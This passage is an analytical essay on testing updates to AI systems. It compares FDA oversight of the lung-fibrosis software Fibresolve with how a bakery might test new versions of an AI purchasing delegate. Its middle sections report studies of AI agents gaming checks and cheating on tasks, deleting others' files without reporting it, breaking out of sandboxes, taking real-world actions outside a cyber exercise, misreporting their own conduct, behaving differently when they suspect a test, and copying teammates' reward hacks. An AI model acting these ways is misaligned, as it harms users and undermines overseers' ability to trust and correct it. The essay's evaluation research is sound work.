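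A stricter margin would have had a drawback too. IPF is uncommon, and with only 83 cases, each patient accounts for 1.2 percentage points. An update exactly as good as version 1 could fail a tight margin by chance. Still, doctors who rely on the program would probably want to know how large a loss in performance its maker may accept. FDA recommends that the public summary of a plan include the performance requirements for its changes. The FDA summary for Fibresolve specifies "non-inferior absolute performance" but does not give the margin.

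### Using the same patients for both versions

The 300 patients were the same ones on whom IMVARIA had tested version 1 for its original authorization, in a study called PUFAIR. Reusing them avoided the work of assembling a new group and allowed an exact comparison of the two versions. But the developers already knew a good deal about version 1's mistakes on these patients. In *A Machine Learning System to Indicate Diagnosis of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Non-Invasively*, Ahmad, Mooney and colleagues (2024) had found that the IPF patients whom the program missed had better lung function than those it identified. The median FVC of the missed patients was 64.5% of the expected value, against 54.0% for the others.

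FVC later became one of the inputs to version 2. This may have had nothing to do with the earlier finding, because FVC is a standard measure in IPF and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say they used it for its clinical value. But three people are authors of both papers, so at least some of the second study's team knew how version 1 had failed on the test patients. A test set can influence a new version in this way even if no test patient enters the training data. The benefit here was probably small, since both versions detected only 11.8% of IPF cases among patients whose FVC was above 75% of the expected value.

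The age of the data is a more serious limitation. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, and FDA warned in its review of version 1, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, that the results might not apply to modern equipment. FDA also doubted whether diagnoses made in those years matched current practice, and required IMVARIA to study the device on modern scans after release. Testing version 2 on the old scans does not address these doubts.

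More than half of the test scans also fell outside the device's labeling, which requires CT slices no more than 3 millimeters thick. Only 137 of the 300 patients had scans that met this requirement. In this group, version 2 identified 23 of 40 IPF patients and version 1 identified 22. Version 2 correctly cleared 82 of the 97 others, and version 1 cleared 80. These results are reassuring, but the group is small, and the researchers report the non-inferiority test only for all 300 patients.

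A non-inferiority test can't make up for weak evidence about the reference version, and FDA had strong reservations about the evidence for version 1. In the original study, the program's specificity had to exceed 80%, and its sensitivity had to be at least comparable to that of a panel of experts. The experts identified only 13% of IPF patients but correctly cleared 96% of the others. The program was therefore compared with the experts only on sensitivity, where they did badly, and could pass with a much lower specificity than theirs. FDA objected that this "favors the device in both comparisons", but authorized the program because it saw a "small probable benefit" in a disease that is hard to diagnose.

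The second study uses a fixed 30% threshold for sensitivity instead of the expert panel. It describes its endpoints as those of the original device, but neither FDA's review nor Ahmad and colleagues mention a 30% threshold among the primary endpoints. The study can show only that version 2 is close to version 1, so any uncertainty about how much version 1 helps patients also applies to version 2.

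IMVARIA's chief executive, Joshua Reicher, co-wrote the study. A PCCP relies on the maker to test its own updates, so the company's involvement is normal, but it is a reason to want an independent check. The study of modern scans that FDA required could provide new patients for that check, if IMVARIA runs both versions of the device on their scans and lets someone outside the company compare the results.

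## Testing a changed AI delegate

IMVARIA could count Fibresolve's mistakes because specialists had already diagnosed every patient in the test. A negotiation has no known correct result to compare against. If the bakery's delegate buys flour at $495 a ton, only the mill knows whether it would have accepted $480. Testers therefore have to decide what counts as a good result before they can test a new version of a delegate. No regulator has set these criteria for delegates, so any set is still a proposal.

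### What could serve as the right answer

Price is the easiest part to score, at least in a practice negotiation where the tester controls both sides. The tester gives the simulated mill a lowest acceptable price, F, which the delegate can't see. The owner's limit is B, and the two sides agree on a price P. The delegate's share of the available gain is then:

S = (B − P) / (B − F)

Suppose the owner's limit is $520 and the mill's floor is $470. A version that settles at $480 captures 80% of the gain, and one that settles at $510 captures 20%. A version scores zero if it fails to reach a deal that was possible. Without that rule, a version could score well by walking away from every difficult mill. Some practice mills should also have a floor above $520, so that the right result is no deal.

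In a real purchase the floor is unknown, and the best substitute is probably a published flour or wheat price for the same day. The published price is a rough reference, because a mill's price also depends on quality, distance and how busy the mill is. It works better for comparing two versions of the delegate than for judging one, since the same errors affect both.

The owner also has to put a price on other terms, such as the benefit to the bakery of having thirty days to pay and the cost of a large minimum volume. The owner has to set these values before the test, for the same reason that FDA holds a device maker to its stated reference standard.

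Ordinary software can count some breaches of the mandate, such as an order over the price limit or a contract longer than twelve months. People have to judge the rest, such as giving a second mill only a token contract. A second AI model could read all the transcripts and pass the doubtful ones to a person, but someone would need to check how many breaches that model misses.

Deciding when to ask for approval is more like making a diagnosis. The tester writes a set of situations, and the owner marks in advance the ones in which the delegate must ask her. Sensitivity is the share of marked situations in which the delegate asks, and specificity is the share of unmarked situations in which it proceeds without asking. The owner needs both figures because a delegate that asked about everything would have perfect sensitivity but save her no work.

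To test for disclosure, the tester can give the delegate private facts that would help the mill, such as the fact that the bakery's current supplier has just cancelled. Software can search the delegate's messages for direct statements of these facts but will miss hints. To catch hints, the tester can show the messages to someone who doesn't know the owner's limit and ask them to guess it. If guesses based on the new version's messages are much more accurate than those based on the old version's, the new version probably reveals more.

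The owner can't rely on asking the delegate whether it broke a rule, although asking would take less work than testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked models about their conduct after cybersecurity tests in which they had tried to cheat. The models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may have been honest misunderstanding of the rules, but the owner would still get a wrong report.

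### Goodwill and fair refusals

These scores won't measure everything the owner wants from a delegate. A mill that feels cheated may still sign, then put the bakery last in the queue when flour is short the following year. A delegate that wins an extra $5 a ton by bluffing about a rival offer scores better on price, but the harm comes later, and the owner may not be able to trace it to the bluff. She could count renewals, complaints and late deliveries, but a one-year contract produces only one renewal decision, and the model may have been replaced several times by then.

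Refusals are also difficult to judge because the owner never sees the contract she would have had. A doctor who sends a patient home, by contrast, can learn from follow-up that the patient was ill after all. The owner may find out that prices rose after the delegate turned down a real offer, but the refusal may still have been sensible. Practice negotiations help because the tester knows whether a deal was possible. They help less when the delegate refuses on grounds of fairness or honesty, for instance because the mill wants a false statement on an invoice. People can disagree about such cases, so the owner would have to say in advance what she regards as right.

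The owner could judge goodwill by reading a dozen transcripts from each version, and veto the update if she dislikes the tone. This is less objective than a price score and takes some of her time, but it covers something she cares about that the scores leave out. It would be a mistake to turn goodwill into a number only to fit it into the criteria.

### How much depends on the model

Most of this testing is needed only if capable models differ in how well they bargain, and experiments suggest that they do. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain with one another over real consumer products. The selling model was given the wholesale cost, and the buying model had a fixed budget. Different models got significantly different deals for their users, and some agreed to pay more than the budget allowed.

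Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this with real belongings in *Project Deal* (2026). It gave 69 employees $100 each and let Claude agents buy and sell for them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. People with the stronger model got better deals, and those with the weaker one generally didn't notice they were doing worse. The participants were volunteers at one company trading small items with colleagues, so the size of the gap may not carry over to flour, but the owner still can't count on noticing a worse negotiator from its results.

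Which product an agent picks from a list of offers also depends on the model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a mock online shop, randomly varying details such as where each product appeared on the page. The agents favored certain positions, but these differed between models and even between versions of one model, so an update could drastically change which products they bought. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found that customers' agents favored the first offer in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where they dealt with agents for businesses. A fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

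The models in the 2025 experiments are now old, and current ones may have lost these habits. The experiments are still a good guide to what a test should vary, such as the order of offers. A tester who always presents the best mill first would give a perfect score to a delegate that just takes the first offer.

### How conduct changes between versions

Most evidence about updates comes from tests of whether agents follow rules. None of the tests below involved purchasing, but they matter to the bakery because a delegate that breaks a rule to finish a task is likely to be unreliable at staying within its mandate.

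Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, publishes one such measure in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A purchasing delegate that cancelled a colleague's order to stay within budget would be doing much the same thing.

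Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what an agent can reach, and counted the scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside it, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). AISI's cybersecurity tests covered a broader range of behavior. They gave models a hidden piece of data to find and counted any action that was banned or outside the task, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

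| Models compared | What the test counted | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon | Runs with cheating on ordinary tasks (Gray Swan) | 62.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | Runs with cheating on ordinary tasks (Gray Swan) | 14.1% | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 | Scenarios in which the model used outside credentials or files (Anthropic) | 39% | 3.1% |
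| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs with cheating in cybersecurity tests (AISI) | 14.1% | 12.6% |

The percentages in different rows can't be compared because the tests differ so much. The first row shows the largest change, but the two Google models may not be successive versions of one product, so part of the gap may reflect differences between product lines. The two Opus models are a better example of a single update, but the measurement is imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.1 came between the two Mythos models compared here, so the fall from 39% to 3.1% may have happened over two updates.

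For the last row of the table, AISI ran each model 475 times. GPT-5.5, which was released between the two models shown, cheated in 11.4% of its runs. The differences between these three successive versions could easily be due to chance, so they show no clear improvement. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra, however, had the lowest rate of all on Gray Swan's test, at 0.8%.

A version name is also a poor guide. Gray Swan measured a rate of 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, more than twice the rate for Gemini 4 Neon, but an owner who had authorized "later releases in the Gemini 4 series" would have authorized both.

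An update that improves one kind of conduct may not improve the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports better results than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse ones in conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Of the models Anthropic compared as agents, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate security work but refused malicious requests least often. A single overall score could have hidden these differences. A delegate needs a separate criterion for each kind of conduct that matters, much as a device maker has to check sensitivity and specificity separately.

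Capability alone doesn't explain the differences. The Decoder's article *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes a passage in which AISI attributes much of the cheating to the particular techniques a developer used in training. The owner won't normally know when those techniques change. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists the possibility that a model's tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment.

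These results support testing each new version, but not a general fear of updates. Most of the changes in the table were improvements, and an owner who refused every update would have kept the model that cheated in 62.8% of runs. But last year's version passing its test is weak evidence of how this year's will behave.

### Counterparties that learn

A criterion for a medical device can stay fixed partly because lungs don't change in response to the software, but a mill can change how it negotiates in response to an AI delegate. Suppose the new version always improves its offer after a third refusal. It does well in a test against a scripted mill that refuses twice. Once it is in use, the sales staff at a real mill, or the AI agent that sells for them, may discover the pattern within weeks and start refusing three times. The bakery then pays more, even though neither the model nor the acceptance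 criterion has changed.

Sellers have more incentive to look for such patterns when more buyers use the same model. No mill would study one bakery's purchasing manager that closely. But if thousands of buyers use delegates built on one model, a seller who finds a trick that works on it can try it on one buyer after another and profit on each contract.

The best reply is to test the new version against opponents who are trying to win. The tester can have several models play the mill, give them transcripts of the new version's earlier negotiations, and reward them for finding a weakness. People can look for weaknesses too, as they do in Gray Swan's public competitions, where participants try to make models misbehave. In the competition held from November 16 to 27, 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant.

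Even at the lower rate of 0.3% per attempt, a seller who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. A seller who learns from each failure probably has a higher chance. Once a seller finds a trick that works reliably, the original rate no longer applies to later attempts that use it.

Even testing against determined opponents only shows how the new version handles the tactics they found in the time they had. Real sellers have more time to find others, and more money at stake. The owner could rerun the test every few months with new opponents, which would catch some of the decline in performance. But testing would then be a continuing expense instead of one incurred once per update, and a bakery would have to share it with other customers.

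Other agents can change a delegate's conduct without trying to exploit it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. The effect carried over to a new problem, on which 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

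Vaid studied teammates, and a delegate may well be more suspicious of a message from a mill than of a colleague's work. But a larger firm might run several delegates that share notes on past deals. If one finds it can avoid asking for approval by splitting an order in two, the others may copy it. Testing each delegate alone would miss this, so the firm should test them together, with a shared record that includes some bad examples.

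### Failures too rare to turn up in a test

Most negotiations put little of the bakery's money at risk, but an occasional one could commit it to buying far more flour than it can use, or to paying in advance a mill that then fails. If a version of the delegate makes such a mistake once in a thousand negotiations, a test of a hundred will probably contain none. Even if one did occur, it would hardly affect the result of a non-inferiority test on average price.

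A tester can write rare situations instead of waiting for them to come up. The practice mill can offer a generous discount for payment in advance, hide a minimum volume in the eleventh clause, or claim that the owner has already agreed by telephone. A tester learns more about dangerous mistakes from a hundred negotiations like these than from a hundred routine ones. Gray Swan's scenarios similarly give agents an opportunity to cheat that many everyday tasks wouldn't.

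Testers have to think of a failure before they can test for it. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access to find out how capable it was. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The failure was not rare, but it surprised the testers, who no longer allow internet access by default.

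Failure rates from written scenarios are also hard to convert into expected losses. Suppose the delegate wrongly pays in advance in 4% of the scenarios that tempt it to. The owner doesn't know how often real mills will do the same. If they do so in one negotiation in fifty, the overall failure rate is less than one in a thousand, but it could be much higher if mills learn that the trick works. She can use the 4% to compare two versions, which is what an update test needs, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much money to put at risk.

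Pooling results across customers would help with both difficulties. The firm that sells the delegate may handle thousands of negotiations a week, so its records would regularly show failures too rare for one bakery to see. But customers' mandates differ, and a contract that would ruin a bakery may suit a supermarket. Customers may also object to sharing their terms.

Software outside the model can limit the loss from unmeasured failures that a simple rule can catch, for instance by refusing any large advance payment. It won't detect the minimum volume hidden in the contract unless it can read contracts as well as the delegate does.

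### Models that recognize a test

The third threat arises only with capable models. A CT program can't detect whether a scan belongs to a study, but a language model can often infer that a conversation is artificial and may then behave differently. A delegate that behaves well in a practice negotiation therefore might not do so in a real one.

AI models now commonly guess that they are being tested. AISI discusses these guesses in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), its December 2 report on recent models. In 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

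A careful delegate might wonder whether a strange offer is a test and still do exactly what it would have done anyway. Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for signs of the more worrying case, in which awareness of a test shapes a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. It also argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in those choices. This matters for testing an update because a comparison between two versions might still be fair if awareness made both behave slightly better, but would favor the newer version if it recognized tests more often.

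This makes the improvement in the table harder to interpret. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2, which did much better than Mythos 5 in the weakened sandbox, also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. According to Anthropic, this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Anthropic and AISI both examined the July incident and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute between them over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Both probably played some part, but an outsider has no good way to tell how much each contributed.

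A tester can make practice negotiations more realistic by cutting off a real exchange with a mill just before a decision and having each version of the delegate write the next message. Both versions then face identical circumstances, as in the paired study of Fibresolve, and the text has none of the oddities of an invented mill. However, the tester can compare only that one message, because the mill's later messages were replies to the old version. The tester should also keep the exchanges private, as Gray Swan does with its test items, for the same reason that device makers sequester their test data.

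Trials on real transactions go further. For a few weeks, software randomly assigns each small order, capped at perhaps $500, to the old version or the new one. The mills are real and can adapt, and the delegate's conduct has consequences. Such a trial partly addresses all three threats, and I expect most cautious buyers would want one before handing over a large contract.

Its main weakness is sample size. If the bakery places ten small orders a month and a new model arrives every six weeks, each of the two versions handles about seven orders before the next update. The versions also never negotiate the same purchase, so luck affects the comparison more than in a paired test.

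The low spending limit makes the trial safe but also less informative. A delegate that behaves well when buying $500 of sugar may behave worse when more is at stake, as in a flour contract worth about $100,000, and mills have little reason to use their best tricks on a small order. The owner could raise the limit in stages, but each stage takes time and puts more of her money at risk.

Even when a transaction is real, the model may not treat it as real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident in simulation to study the model's reasoning. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers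 showed similar behavior, though less prominently.

A delegate could make the same mistake about a mill. It might then behave unusually well, making the trial results look better than they should, or it might bluff and break promises because it assumed nobody would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests that it believed the situation was simulated. The bakery owner could adopt that rule in her own criteria. A version that broke the mandate in a practice negotiation would fail, regardless of what it believed about the situation. Keeping to the mandate there would qualify a version only for a small live trial.

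## Stopping small losses from adding up over many updates

If each new version only has to be nearly as good as the one before, every update can pass its test while the product gets steadily worse. Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and the margin allows each update to be up to 5 points worse than the version it replaces. Sensitivity could fall to 85% after the first update, 80% after the second and 40% after the tenth. Statisticians call this bio-creep. The name comes from drug trials, where a company may test a new drug against one that regulators accepted as not much worse than an older drug.

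Fifty points is the worst case. An update that really loses the full 5 points will seldom pass, because the maker has to show that the loss is smaller than that. Updates with smaller losses pass more often, especially when the test is larger. If an update is truly 2.5 points worse and the measured difference has a standard error (its typical error due to chance) of 2 points, the update has about a 24% chance of passing. With four times as many test cases, the standard error halves and the chance rises to about 71%. The larger test is working correctly, since a loss of 2.5 points is within the margin, but ten such updates would still add up to a loss of 25 points.

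The best evidence on bio-creep in AI devices comes from simulations, partly because few devices have been updated many times. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) found reports of retraining on new data for fewer than 2% of FDA-authorized AI devices.

### What counts as an acceptable update

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) treats the approval of updates as a long sequence of hypothesis tests. In each period, the developer proposes a new model, and an automatic rule uses new patient data to determine whether to approve it. The developer may propose any model, including a worse one. It might do so without meaning harm, because the model uses fewer inputs or costs less to run. The company that supplies an AI delegate's model could have the same reasons.

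They then defined an acceptable update. Let m(f) be the score of the existing model f on some measure, such as sensitivity, and let ε be the margin for that measure. A new model g is an acceptable replacement for f if:

m(g) ≥ m(f) − ε on every measure, and m(g) > m(f) on at least one measure

The new model must be better at something and not much worse at anything. This is a sensible standard for a single update, because developers often have to give up a little specificity to gain sensitivity, but it lets small losses add up over a series of updates. Suppose a model starts at 80% on both measures, with a margin of 5 points. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The next does the opposite. Each new model is an acceptable replacement for the one just before it, but both measures are now 78.75%. The developer could repeat this pair of updates indefinitely,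 losing another 1.25 points on each measure each time.

### Four approval rules and an error budget

Feng and colleagues compared several rules for approving updates, including these four:

- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Reset** tests each update against the latest approved version.
- **Baseline** tests each update against the first version.
- **BAC** tests each update against every version approved so far, and limits the errors over a run of updates.

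Reset and Baseline test at the 5% level, so an unacceptable update has at most a 5% chance of passing. These chances add up when a developer proposes dozens of updates.

BAC takes its name from the bad approval count, which it keeps below a set limit. An approval is bad if the new version is not an acceptable replacement for one or more of the versions approved earlier. Let b(t) equal 1 if the rule makes a bad approval in period t, and 0 otherwise. For a window of W periods before the current period T, the count is:

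BAC = E[b(T − W) + b(T − W + 1) + … + b(T)]

E is the expected value, the average over chance differences between sets of patients. Feng and colleagues set W to 15 and the limit to 0.2, so the chance of at least one bad approval within a window was at most 20%.

To stay under the limit, the rule gives each test a share of an error budget, and the shares within a window can total at most 20%. If the developer proposes fifteen updates, each could get about 1.3%, compared with the 5% that Reset allows every time. Comparing an update with many earlier versions uses no extra budget, because the rule starts with the oldest version and stops at the first failure.

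Once a test drops out of the window, its share of the budget becomes available again. If the window never ended, the rule would eventually use up its budget, and hardly any update could pass. A limited window avoids this but lets errors accumulate over longer periods. If each window allows an average of 0.2 bad approvals, ten consecutive windows could contain two on average.

### What happened in the simulations

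Feng and colleagues ran each scenario 50 times, with a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end:

| What the developer proposed | No updates | Blind | Reset | Baseline | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily worse models | 79% | No better than chance | 72% | 78% | 78% |
| Improving models, then alternating decline and improvement | 70% | 71% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
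| The same model retrained on more and more data | 57% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Models that were worse on average, but whose ranking kept shifting | 77% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 63% |

Final specificity was within a point of these figures, except that it was 69% without updates in the third scenario.

In the first scenario, the developer alternated between the two measures, as in the example above. Reset approved about nine updates because each looked acceptable compared with the version before it. BAC approved about one. It compares updates with the original version, and the second update in each pair leaves both measures below the original, so it fails. Baseline makes the same comparison and did equally well in this scenario.

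Baseline's weakness appeared in the second scenario. The first version scored only about 70%, and the proposed models improved for fifteen periods before they began to alternate between declining and improving. By then, a model that had fallen back to 75% still scored higher than the first version. Baseline approved 42 updates on average, and its approved models declined and improved along with the proposals. BAC and Reset kept most of the early improvement because they also compared each proposal with a recent, better version. Reset avoided bio-creep this time because the declining models were worse on both measures, and it required an update to be better on at least one.

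In the third scenario, all the rules that allowed updates reached about the same sensitivity in the end, but the more cautious ones took longer. Over the 40 periods, average sensitivity was 92% under Blind, 84% under Reset and just under 83% under BAC. Patients in the early periods got a worse model under BAC because it required stronger evidence before approving an update. Feng and colleagues also tried a variant that adds extra budget whenever a model is clearly better than an earlier benchmark, but it helped only slightly. When the developer kept proposing large improvements, average sensitivity was 75.7% under the variant, 75.3% under BAC and 79.0% under Blind.

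If a developer's updates are nearly always good, a strict rule does more harm than a lax one, but whoever writes the rule seldom knows in advance whether the updates will be that good.

In the last scenario, every model's performance rose and fell in a regular cycle, and each proposed model was worse on average than the version in use. BAC rejected almost all of the proposals when the cycles were in sync. But when they were out of sync, a proposed model could temporarily outperform the version in use. BAC approved some models while they were ahead, and their performance then fell.

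The final figures of 63% and 77% exaggerate the damage, because the simulation stopped when the original model was doing unusually well and its replacements unusually badly. Average sensitivity over the whole run was 69% with BAC and 71% without updates. Still, the error budget didn't protect against the loss, because it relies on recent results being a guide to the next period. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of models is reasonably stable before using BAC.

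The ranking of two purchasing delegates could shift in a similar way. After a good harvest, when mills compete for customers, a version that bargains hard may get the better price. In a shortage, the mill can sell to someone else, and a more flexible version may do better. If the bakery tests only after good harvests, it may install the hard bargainer just before a shortage. The ranking could also reverse if mills learn a version's habits. A tester can at least simulate a shortage in practice negotiations, whereas a device maker usually has to wait for its patient population to change.

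### Why refusing all updates is not safe either

Keeping the original version for good, as the last scenario might suggest doing, can let errors grow. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) gives evidence of this from two real datasets. One model predicted deaths in intensive care, and its error score rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years without updates. Another predicted the star rating of a Yelp review from its text. Its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars, although the task had not changed.

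Feng's solution is to run several approval strategies side by side and rely more on those that have done well recently. If a strategy has weight w and its latest loss is L, its new weight is proportional to:

w × exp(−λL)

A larger λ makes the weights respond faster. The software can also abstain from making a prediction, for instance by referring the patient to a specialist, which counts as a fixed loss of δ. The developer can then choose settings that keep the average loss at or below δ + ε, where ε is again a margin. This bound holds even if the developer proposes bad updates, as long as conditions don't change by more than an assumed amount from one period to the next.

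In four simulations, a version with twelve strategies did at least as well as the best single strategy. It abstained more when updates kept turning out badly, and less when conditions were stable.

For a delegate, abstaining would mean asking the owner, and δ would be the loss from taking up her time. The guarantee would then be fairly weak. On average, the delegate would do at most slightly worse than if it asked her about everything, which she wanted to avoid. In Feng's simulations, ε was 60% of δ, so the difference may not be slight. The method also needs the correct answer for every case soon afterwards, and a real negotiation rarely provides one. The bakery could still use the basic idea without the mathematics, by having a new version ask more often until it has built up a record.

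### Telling a better model from an easier test

When conditions change, the test cases should change too, or they stop resembling the cases the system will handle. But a higher score may then mean only that the new cases are easier. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures to separate improvement in the system from changes in the test cases. Everyone who wrote the paper works at FDA, but it does not set policy.

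Learning is the new model's score on the new data minus the old model's score on the same data. Potential is the old model's score on the old data minus its score on the new data, so it measures how much harder the new cases are for an unchanged model. Retention is an average of the new model's scores on earlier datasets, weighted toward the most recent. In one invented example, performance appears to rise from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update. But the old model also scores 0.8 on the new data, so learning is zero and the update didn't cause the rise.

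Retention matters because a gain in one place can hide a loss in another. *Regulating AI Adaptation* describes models that detect a collapsed lung on X-rays. Their AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell by as much as 0.18 at new hospitals. Retraining on data from a new hospital raised the AUC there by up to 0.23 but made performance at the original hospital significantly worse. A delegate retrained on negotiations with large mills might likewise get worse at dealing with small ones, and the bakery would notice only if it kept some of the old practice negotiations for testing.

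### How reused test cases can mislead

Reusing old test cases brings back the risk that developers will tailor their updates to those cases. A simulation in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* shows how large this risk can be. It started with the best possible model, so any change would make it worse. A simulated developer then tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases, continuing in the direction of any change that passed. Each test had a false-approval rate of 10%.

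In 75% of runs, the developer got at least one worse model approved. By the end, AUC appeared from the test to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. This happened even though the developer learned only whether each change had passed, so hiding the detailed scores is not enough by itself. When all 50 tests also shared one error budget, the chance of approving any worse model stayed within 10%.

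How the budget is divided greatly affects how many good updates are approved. The developer's next proposal may depend on every earlier pass or failure, so fifteen tests can unfold in thousands of ways. A simple correction splits the budget equally among all the possibilities, leaving very little for any one test. In a second simulation, where most updates were improvements, this correction approved two updates on average. The best method approved 5.5, and the final model had an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.75. This method passed each successful test's share of the budget on to later tests. It also had the developer describe a series of hypothetical updates in advance, and tested real updates less strictly if they stayed close to those descriptions. A developer that plans its changes, as a PCCP requires, could therefore get more of them approved with the same data.

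Reuse is less of a problem for a delegate's price tests, because a tester can easily generate new practice negotiations. Cases where the owner has marked whether the delegate must ask her are scarcer, since each takes her time. She could tell the firm that sells the delegate only whether a version passed, but the firm can't easily fix a fault it knows nothing about. She might do better to show it the cases its version failed and then replace them.

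*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a framework for reusing data from one model's clinical trial in the next, but warns that changing conditions could make such reuse invalid. The same caution applies to reusing a bakery's past contracts, because they reflect last year's flour market as well as the delegate in use then.

### FDA's comparisons with earlier versions

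FDA asks makers to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version, which combines Baseline with Reset. This would stop the steady decline in the first scenario, but it can still let a device lose most of an improvement. Suppose the original has a sensitivity of 80%, the first update raises it to 90%, and later updates lower it to 86%, 82% and 78%. With a margin of 5 points, every update passes both comparisons, yet the device ends up 12 points below its best version. BAC would have stopped the decline at 86%, because 82% is 8 points below 90%.

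In an appendix to the guidance, FDA comes closer to BAC by suggesting that makers explain how they will compare a new version with "previously validated versions, including the original version". A maker that compared each update with all of these versions would close the gap. FDA doesn't recommend a shared error budget, but it does ask about repeated use of test data, which gives makers a reason to propose one.

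In section 515C(c) (official text on govinfo), Congress required a company seeking 510(k) clearance to compare its device only with the version of an existing device that FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under a PCCP. Without this rule, one company could let its device get slightly worse under its plan, and a competitor could win clearance by matching the weaker version. The competitor's own plan might then allow a further decline, which a third company could match.

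The rule also means that if the first company has greatly improved its device under its plan, a competitor only has to match the older, weaker version. That may be acceptable in exchange for a fixed reference, since FDA has reviewed the evidence for that version and a competitor can find out what it has to match.

The reference version can still change. If the company later files a new 510(k) for the changed device and FDA clears it, competitors may use that version as a predicate. FDA expects the application to summarize the changes already made and describe how the device now performs, but does not intend to re-review whether each change under the plan was adequate. A gradual loss could therefore become part of the new reference version unless a reviewer looks at the total change since the original.

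### Applying this to a delegate

No law requires any of these safeguards for AI delegates, but the bakery would have good reason to adopt them. Suppose the delegate that the owner first approved captures 80% of the available gain by buying flour at $480 a ton, as in the earlier example. A margin of 5 percentage points is worth only $2.50 a ton, but after ten updates that each lose the full margin, the delegate would capture just 30% of the gain and pay $505 a ton. On 200 tons, that would cost the bakery an extra $5,000. With a new model every six weeks, ten updates would take a little over a year.

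She could prevent most of this by testing each new version against the one she first approved and every version accepted since, using the same new practice negotiations for all of them. Comparing a new score with the best past score would be biased against the new version, because the best of many scores is probably partly due to luck.

This plan fails if the provider has withdrawn the old models. As a fallback, she could set fixed minimums, such as requiring the delegate to ask in at least 95% of the situations she has marked. Fibresolve's plan also combined a margin with fixed thresholds. A fixed minimum can't fall from one update to the next, but it shares Baseline's weakness of letting the delegate lose any improvement above the minimum.

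An error budget would be relatively easy for her to adopt. If she tested nine updates a year at the 5% level and none of them was acceptable, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one passed. She could instead cap that chance at 10% for the year, which allows about 1.1% for each update. To give a good update the same chance of passing as before, she would need roughly 60% more practice negotiations. Enrolling 60% more patients could be a serious expense for a device maker, but a firm that sells delegates can run extra simulations overnight and share the results among its customers.

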